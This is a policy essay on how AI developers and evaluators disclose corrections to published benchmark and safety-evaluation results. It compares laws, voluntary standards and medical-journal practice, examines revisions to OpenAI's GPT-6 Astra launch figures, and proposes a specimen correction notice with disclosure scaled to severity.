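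An auditor who checks compliance with a framework won't necessarily check answer keys. In the invented case, the audit would be most useful if the developer had promised in its framework to correct published results and reconsider any decision that relied on them, because the auditor could then ask for evidence that it had done so. The promise would also matter in California, where a large developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework. The simplest way to create a duty to correct evaluations under these laws may therefore be for developers to write one into their frameworks.

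The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has the same limits as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU's 3% maximum would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

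A stricter law could require developers to disclose every error they find. One objection is that this would discourage them from looking, since they wouldn't have to disclose errors they hadn't found. The EU's materiality test reduces this problem by excluding trivial mistakes, and California's good-faith exemption reduces it by protecting honest ones. But under the materiality test, the developer is the first to judge whether an error is material, and has the most to lose from deciding that it is.

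### Standards for AI evaluations

Voluntary standards cover evaluation methods in more detail than the laws do. Nearly all of them require evaluators to record their settings, but few require a history of changes, and those few mostly cover changes made before publication.

NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) as a draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through them by number: the evaluator should document the settings, track results, debug the evaluation, and share its details and data. Releasing transcripts is an "emerging" practice. These steps would give the developer in the invented case most of what it needs to correct the score, but none of them covers telling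 readers about the correction.

The Princeton researchers want the draft to cover reliability as well as accuracy. They found grading errors in tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents. If an agent is confident in a right answer that the key marks as wrong, it looks overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified grading, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. An evaluator who fixes an answer key and updates only the accuracy figure may therefore leave other wrong numbers in the same report.

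The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft and asks evaluators to record both their settings and how they arrived at them. If they adjust a prompt or scoring rule, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, as well as which settings they tried and discarded. When they find a bug, they should decide whether to re-run the affected part of the evaluation and note any fix.

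That is close to what a reader of a corrected result would want, but the International Network's guide requires it for tuning and debugging, when the evaluator is still preparing the evaluation. The guide has no procedure for errors found after publication, so a developer who followed it, published 57% and then discovered the faulty key would find no instructions for notifying readers.

The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, covers the reports that developers publish with new models. Its first version, from August 2025, applies to tests of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria. Developers should give the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the grading process and the number of runs. They should also state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those thresholds before or after running the test.

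STREAM's criteria therefore cover settings but not a history of changes. A reader could tell from a complete STREAM report that a change from 57% to 63% crosses an important threshold, but the developer could meet every criterion without announcing the correction. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, so a report can score well even if the evaluation is badly flawed.

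STREAM counts information only if it appears in the model report itself, so that readers have the evidence in one place. Extending this rule to revisions in future versions would be useful, because a developer couldn't then comply by publishing the new score in a blog post and leaving the old report as it was.

Adding a change history would fit STREAM's aims. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to avoid unnecessary work for developers and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences, which would usually be enough for a correction too. They also complain that developers modify published benchmarks without clearly explaining how. Their example of a modification comes from the o3 report, for which OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025)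 compared STREAM with three model reports that predate it, partly to find out which recommendations needed revising.

NIST is also working on a standard for public documentation of AI models and datasets. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has separate sections on correctness, freshness and maintainability, so it treats documentation as something developers have to maintain. The standard will be voluntary, and "shall" in it means only that a developer who doesn't comply can't claim to follow the standard.

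EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has a practical rule for recording changes in lm-evaluation-harness, its open-source package for running benchmarks. Each task has a version number, which the software prints beside the score. When a change affects results, contributors should raise the number and add a dated line to the task's changelog explaining what they fixed. An example in the project's instructions is a bug in answer extraction that had led to underestimated performance.

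The version number identifies the code that produced a score and the changelog explains how that code changed, so together they cover both settings and history. But if a developer publishes a score from version 0 of a task and EleutherAI later releases version 1 to fix a bug, the software doesn't update the developer's report. A reader has to notice the old version number, find the changelog and work out whether the bug affected that model's score.

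### Clinical trials and journals

McCaslin and colleagues mention CONSORT, a checklist of what researchers should report when they publish a randomised trial, as an example for the AI field to learn from. In separate items, the 2010 version required researchers to report any changes to the trial's outcomes and important changes to its methods after the trial began, with reasons. The 2025 version combines these items and adds analyses that the researchers hadn't planned.

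CONSORT is a guideline, but many journals require authors to follow it. Readers can check for undeclared changes by comparing a trial's published report with its public registration, as the COMPare project did.

CONSORT covers changes made before publication. For errors found later, many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Under these recommendations, a journal should correct an error of fact by promptly publishing a notice that details the change and cites the original paper. It should also post a new version of the paper with the date of the change, and archive the old version with a prominent note that a newer one exists.

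A more serious error may require the journal to retract the paper, which means publicly withdrawing its findings. If the error was honest and the underlying research is still sound, the journal can retract the paper and publish a corrected version. This would be a good model for the invented case, because the correction overturns the developer's original conclusion, but the laboratory test may still be useful once the developer has fixed the key.

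The editors' recommendations also distinguish corrections from updates. For example, a treatment guideline revised based on new evidence is a new publication rather than a correction to the old one. An AI evaluator who switches to a better harness would likewise need to publish a new result, not a correction notice.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, also recommends that a retraction notice link to the retracted paper, give the reason for the retraction and name who is retracting it. An editor can retract a paper even if its authors object.

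In the US, some of these duties are law. Regulations for ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's public trial registry, require the person responsible for a trial to correct errors in its posted results within a few weeks of discovering them. None of the AI laws above has a comparable rule for public evaluation results.

### What AI reporting lacks

AI evaluators have no shared public registry like ClinicalTrials.gov. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators decide on their experiments and draft their report before they get access to the model, and STREAM includes a question about it. But outsiders can't check a plan that the evaluator keeps private. In the invented case, the developer could say that it had always meant to treat 65% as the threshold, and readers would need a dated public plan to check that claim.

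AI reports also usually have no independent editor. The company that publishes a model report often runs the tests, decides whether an error is serious and writes any correction. The developer in the invented case would have to announce that its own product may be more dangerous than it had claimed. A journal editor has less at stake in any one paper and can publish a notice even if the authors object.

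Illinois's auditors and the EU's AI Office could do part of an editor's job, but neither is a close substitute. The auditors check compliance with a framework once a year, and the AI Office receives reports that may not be public. For tests that are too sensitive to publish, STREAM allows a developer to give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. That body could also confirm that a corrected score was right without revealing the questions.

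Even an independent editor can't help readers who never see the correction notice. Journals link these notices to the original papers, and databases such as PubMed display retractions beside the papers' records. But AI scores spread through leaderboards, press reports and other companies' comparison charts, usually without a link that would lead readers to a correction. Someone who copied the 57% score into a comparison chart would have to check the developer's website again to learn about the change.

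But copying the journals' process exactly would be too slow. The journals that published COMPare's letters typically took months to do so, and a developer may release a new model in that time. AI evaluators can publish a correction the same day, so they mainly need to copy the journals' separation between the person who made the error and the person who decides whether to announce it.

### The rules side by side

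The table gives the rules that bear most directly on a revised evaluation.

| Document | Binding or voluntary | What triggers an update | What must be disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Binding; enforcement since August 2026 | Documentation is no longer up to date | Current documentation, including evaluation results | AI Office, on request |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary | The case for accepting the model's risks is materially undermined | Updated report with changelog, version number and date | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
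| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | New or substantially modified model; material change to framework | Transparency report; new framework with justification | Public |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Public and state authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding in stages from January 2027 | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California, plus audit summary and redacted report | Public and state authorities |
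| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | No specific trigger for published results | Settings, evaluation details and data | Readers of the evaluation |
| International Network's guide | Voluntary | Changes during tuning and debugging | Settings; what changed, why and with what effect | Readers of the evaluation |
| STREAM | Voluntary | None after publication | Settings, thresholds and when they were chosen | Readers of the model report |
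| lm-evaluation-harness | Project rule for contributors | A change to a task that affects scores | New version number and changelog entry | Users of the software |
| CONSORT | Voluntary, but many journals require it | Important change after a trial begins | The change and the reason for it | Readers of the paper |
| Medical journal editors' recommendations | Voluntary, adopted by journals | Discovery of an error of fact | Correction notice and dated new version; old version archived | Readers of the journal |

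## What should a notice of change contain?

Within hours of launching GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI changed several benchmark figures in its announcement, and by the next evening it had changed some of them again. It published no notice of change, so readers learned about the revisions from the press. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reconstructed them by comparing archived copies of the announcement.

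OpenAI first put the announcement online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then took it down and republished it later that afternoon. The figures for five benchmarks had changed by about 5:20 p.m. The table shows the largest changes, with the last column taken from a later copy of the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Figure | Sept. 3, 2:23 p.m. | Sept. 3, about 5:20 p.m. | Sept. 4, evening | Later copy |
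|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Some of these changes made Astra look better. Its hallucination rate halved, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 lost almost 10 points in mathematics. Other changes were unfavorable to OpenAI. Sol's higher score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, made Astra's improvement over its predecessor look smaller. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%.

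Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose only 0.2 points, from 57.7% to 57.9%. The software company Vellum still shows what appear to be the early figures for that test. If they are, OpenAI also raised the score of Anthropic's older Fable 5 from 42.0% to 44.5%, a much larger change than the one to its own model.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance".

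That explanation fits some of the changes better than others. The current Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public, so a model's score should come from the other 41. Each problem is then worth 2.4 points. Sol's score fell by one problem, which could easily be noise. Fable 5.1 went from 36 solved problems to 32, then 34, then 36 again. Separate runs could differ that much, but Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes other companies' scores from published leaderboards, and copying a number doesn't add noise. OpenAI may have switched between two published results or found a mistake in its table, but nobody outside the company can tell what happened.

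Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less surprised, because developers are often still adjusting the model, harness and grading in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed about an assessment whenever they revise its results. Such a report wouldn't prove the company acted in good faith, but it would give outsiders something to check.

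OpenAI keeps a dated change log for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's safety testing. On September 22, it recorded in the log that it had revised Astra's HealthBench scores to correct a "misconfiguration". It also put a dated note at the start of the card's HealthBench section, so people who go straight to that section will see it. But neither the log entry nor the note gives the old scores or explains the misconfiguration.

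### What a reader has to decide

A notice of change should give people who have quoted or relied on a score the information they need to decide whether to replace it, whether the new score is more trustworthy, and whether comparisons with other models still hold.

A notice of change should give the old and new values side by side, with the date of the change. Without the old values, readers of the system card can't tell whether the HealthBench correction was trivial or large. They can only guess by comparing the card, which now gives Astra 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, with the launch announcement, which lists 63.4. Both give Sol 60.5. If 63.4 was the old value, the correction increased Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2, which OpenAI could have reported in one line.

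The evaluator should then explain what changed in the tasks, prompt, scaffold, sampling or scoring, and what stayed the same. OpenAI has given two accounts of Sol's ExploitBench scores. It told Fortune that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't buy. In a footnote to the later announcement, it instead called the 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and said that Sol scored 11.5% at "similar settings" when it hit fewer limits. Both accounts may be true, but the first suggests that 5.5% is the fairer figure, and the second suggests 11.5%. Astra's score of 39% is about seven times the lower figure and a little over three times the higher one.

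Sometimes a notice of change may only need to name the setting behind each score. The draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published version listed it as 99.9% or slightly more. ARC Prize's results include 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI's stated policy is to report the best score at any effort, so the draft may have used the maximum-effort score by mistake.

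The notice should also give the model version and the number of test items. A company may have tested a different version from the one it sells. Reuel and Hardy complained that the system card doesn't give the number of items for the hallucination benchmark. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a second run could easily produce 2% by chance. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and a fall to 2% would need another explanation.

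The notice should also say who found the fault, what prompted the search, and whether anyone checked for errors that would have moved scores the other way. If the evaluator began looking because a favored model had done badly, it may have missed faults that raised scores. Product Compass, which publishes a comparison of coding models on two software projects, gives a useful short example for one kind of fault. It labels runs for which it had requested a high reasoning effort but the tool "quietly ran a lower one", and publishes them as corrections. The label identifies the setting, the cause and the direction of the mistake.

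If other models took the same test, the evaluator should state whether it treated them the same way. OpenAI revised the HealthBench scores only for Astra, and didn't state in the change log whether it had checked the older models for the same misconfiguration. It gave better information about Anthropic's models in a footnote to the announcement, at least for HealthBench Professional. OpenAI tested those models itself with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and let Opus 5 answer when the provider refused a request to Fable 5.1, so Fable's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

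A corrected score can also change averages, rankings and statements in the text. According to the announcement, Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate what it can do. If that claim comes from the hallucination benchmark, it fits the figures of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra. With the afternoon's figures, 9.4% and 2%, Sol's rate was almost five times Astra's. An evaluator should check its publications and name each claim that no longer holds. TNW did this for its comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses, naming its launch coverage and a follow-up on claims of human parity.

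Translations also need checking. OpenAI's Filipino version of the announcement gives the older Fable 5 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while the later English copy gives it 87.8%. The difference is one problem, but a reader who sees both pages can't tell which score is right.

Finally, the old version should stay online, clearly marked as old. Forlini could reconstruct OpenAI's changes only because an archive happened to save the page several times that afternoon. ConductAtlas (2026), an independent archive, keeps successive versions of documents such as OpenAI's system cards, with the time of each copy and a summary of the changes. It also records a hash of each version, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone alters the text, the hash changes. Outside archives are a good safeguard, but they can miss a version that was online for only an hour, so the evaluator should keep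 its own copies.

### A specimen notice

Take again the invented developer whose corrected answer key moved its model from 57% to 63% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, past the 60% threshold. Suppose that the test has 200 questions. The developer could publish this notice:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Laboratory troubleshooting test, Model A, first published January 11, 2027 |
| Old and new values | 57% (114 of 200) becomes 63% (126 of 200). The new 95% interval is 56% to 70%. |
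| Dates | We found the first mistake on April 12, posted a warning on April 13 and published this notice on April 23, 2027. |
| What changed | We corrected 18 answers in the key. Model A gained 15 points of credit and lost 3. The questions, prompt, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts are the same. We re-scored the stored answers and did not run the model again. |
| How we found it | An employee noticed a wrong answer while preparing another test. Two biologists who had not seen the models' answers then checked all 200 questions. |
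| Other models | We re-scored Model B, which rises from 49% to 52%. We did not keep Model C's answers, so its old score of 41% is not comparable with the new ones. |
| Other affected results | Model A's average across our four biology tests rises from 61.0% to 62.5%. |
| Claims we withdraw | Our model report said that Model A scored below our 60% threshold. Our launch post said that it lacked expert troubleshooting skills. Neither statement has adequate support now. |
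| Decisions that relied on the result | We used the old score when choosing safeguards for release. We have applied stricter safeguards while we carry out further tests. |
| Old version | Version 1.0 of the report remains online, with a link to this notice. Version 1.1 contains the corrected score. |

The entry on what changed includes the three points that Model A lost, so readers can see that the reviewers corrected mistakes in both directions. The net gain of 12 alone would not have shown this.

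By the same formula, the original score of 57% had an interval from 50% to 64%, so it was never strong evidence that the model's true success rate was below 60%. The developer's conclusion was too confident even before the correction changed it. A careful developer would add this to the notice and reconsider how it uses the threshold.

### More disclosure when more depends on the result

A full notice would be excessive for a misspelled name. The amount of detail should depend on what people might have done differently if they had known about the error. A reasonable scale might look like this:

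| Error | What to publish | Whom to tell directly | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake or broken link | At most a line in the version history | Nobody | When convenient |
| Wrong figure that affects no conclusion | Both values, the date and the cause, beside the figure | Nobody | Together with the correction |
| Error that changes a ranking, trend or headline claim | A full notice | Developers of the affected models, and known users such as leaderboards and research partners | A public warning within days, then the notice once the new scores are ready |
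| Error in a result that supported releasing a model or reducing its safeguards | A full notice, including what the developer has done about the decision | The people who made the decision, outside testers who relied on the result, and the relevant authority | The decision-makers the same day, the others within days |

The size of the change in a score is a poor guide to where an error belongs on this scale. The correction to FrontierMath moved some scores by more than 30 points, but no release decision is known to have depended on them. The invented laboratory score changed by only six points, but the change removed part of the case for releasing a model.

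How much a figure matters also depends on who is using it. Someone comparing Astra with its predecessor, Sol, uses Sol's ExploitBench score only as a baseline. Someone deciding what safeguards Sol needs would want to know that a turn limit may have halved its apparent ability to exploit recent security flaws. Evaluators often don't know who is using their figures, so when unsure, they should choose the higher level of disclosure.

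A correction is urgent when a developer has underestimated a dangerous capability, because people may already be using a model with too little protection. If the developer overestimated the capability, the correction can usually wait for a careful review. For buyers, the urgent corrections are to scores that were too high.

In the most serious cases, the developer should warn people before it has a final corrected score. On the day it finds a credible fault, it can tell the people responsible for the release that the result is under review and give them a rough range for the corrected score. They can then tighten safeguards or pause further deployment while the checking continues. Epoch AI did something similar publicly when it warned about errors in FrontierMath a month before publishing corrected scores. The law may also require the developer to notify others by set deadlines, but the people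 who could still change the release decision should hear first.

Repeated false alarms could teach readers to ignore warnings, which is a reason to check that a fault is real and could affect the conclusion before issuing a public warning. The risk of a false alarm isn't a good reason to keep the news from the people who approved the release, since they can take temporary precautions without a public announcement.

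Direct messages are also useful when a figure has spread. Vellum's page shows that copied scores can outlast the original. The evaluator can't correct other people's pages, but it can write to the leaderboards and partners it knows about, and to journalists who received a draft. It doesn't have to track down every blog, because a notice at the original address should be enough for anyone who follows the link back.

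### Private tests and dangerous capabilities

Describing a faulty question from a private test could reveal it, but an evaluator can still describe the correction as a whole. Readers can judge a good deal from the number of faulty items, the kind of fault, how many items the evaluator repaired or removed, and how each model's score changed. For example, nobody could reconstruct a question from the specimen's entry about 18 wrong answers.

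Epoch AI has shown how much an evaluator can report about a private test. It published two problems from the original Tier 4 as samples. When GPT-5 Pro solved a problem that no other model had solved, Epoch published comments from the problem's author. It also reported separately on problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and those whose solutions it couldn't. An evaluator correcting a private test could report how the correction affects each group of questions without revealing them. If it permanently removes a faulty question, it can publish that question as an example, provided the question doesn't resemble those still in use.

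A notice correcting a confidential answer key can include hashes of the old and new versions. An auditor who later receives the keys in confidence can then confirm that the evaluator hasn't edited them since the notice. Someone could try to guess a short answer key and test each guess against the hash, so the evaluator should add a long random string to each file before hashing it. The hashes don't show whether the new key is right, so a qualified reviewer still needs to check it.

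A correction can be sensitive even if the test questions are safe to publish. Suppose a model scores much higher on a biological weapons test after the evaluator gives it a particular tool. Naming the tool could help someone misuse the model. The evaluator should at least disclose the old and new scores, the threshold, and that a change in tools caused the difference. This lets readers see that the earlier safety claim has failed without showing them how to reproduce the higher score.

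The ExploitBench footnote shows that this is possible in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives both of Sol's scores and mentions the turn limit without describing any exploits. It also announced that Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, but is giving the details only to the software's maintainers. If even a score would reveal too much, a developer could state that the corrected result crosses its published threshold and have a government institute or other independent tester confirm the private details. The developer shouldn't cite secrecy as a reason to leave the old, reassuring score in place.

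### Small teams and the cost of admitting mistakes

An evaluator that finds a mistake can re-score the results it has, re-run the ones that matter most, and list in the notice those it hasn't checked. The notice doesn't require it to repeat every evaluation, since a small evaluator may not have the resources to re-run dozens of models each time. METR acknowledges that limited capacity forces it to skip some models entirely.

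An organization that can't calculate a new value can mark the old one as unreliable and explain why. The smallest useful notice is a dated sentence such as "Model A's score changed from 57% to 63% because we corrected the answer key; we have not re-scored models released before 2026." That takes a few minutes to write. METR's one-line log entry in March was just as quick to write but left out the size and direction of the change.

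Evaluators can also save work by preparing standard labels for common faults, as Product Compass has done for reasoning-effort settings. If the labels indicate severity, readers are less likely to miss an important correction among dozens of minor edits. ConductAtlas, for example, recorded a change to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card on September 5 and marked it "low severity" because OpenAI had only updated some references and links.

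The fear of being punished for honesty is harder to answer. Suppose two evaluators each publish 100 results, 10 of them wrong. One corrects eight of its mistakes, and the other corrects one. The first now has two wrong results and the second has nine, but anyone who favors the evaluator with the fewest corrections would choose the second.

Buyers, journalists and regulators can reduce this problem by asking how an evaluator looks for errors and how quickly it corrects them, instead of counting its notices. They have some reason to assume at first that a mistake was honest. Epoch AI found little sign of systematic exaggeration in its GPQA-Diamond comparison, though the comparison covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and can't show that every later revision was honest.

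An evaluator can also leave out details that would mainly assign blame, such as the name of the employee who made the mistake or an admission of negligence. Readers still need the original and corrected values, the cause, and the claims that no longer hold. Disclosing these may expose a company to criticism or legal trouble, especially if the error supported a release decision. But in that case, keeping quiet leaves people relying on a safety claim that the company knows is unsupported, which is a much more serious fault than the original mistake.

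Silence can also damage a company's reputation. OpenAI first told Fortune that a software bug had kept the announcement offline, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said it had withdrawn the page for a reason it couldn't disclose. It said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures, which may well be true, but the changing explanations made the revisions look more suspicious than a short, dated list of the five affected benchmarks probably would have.
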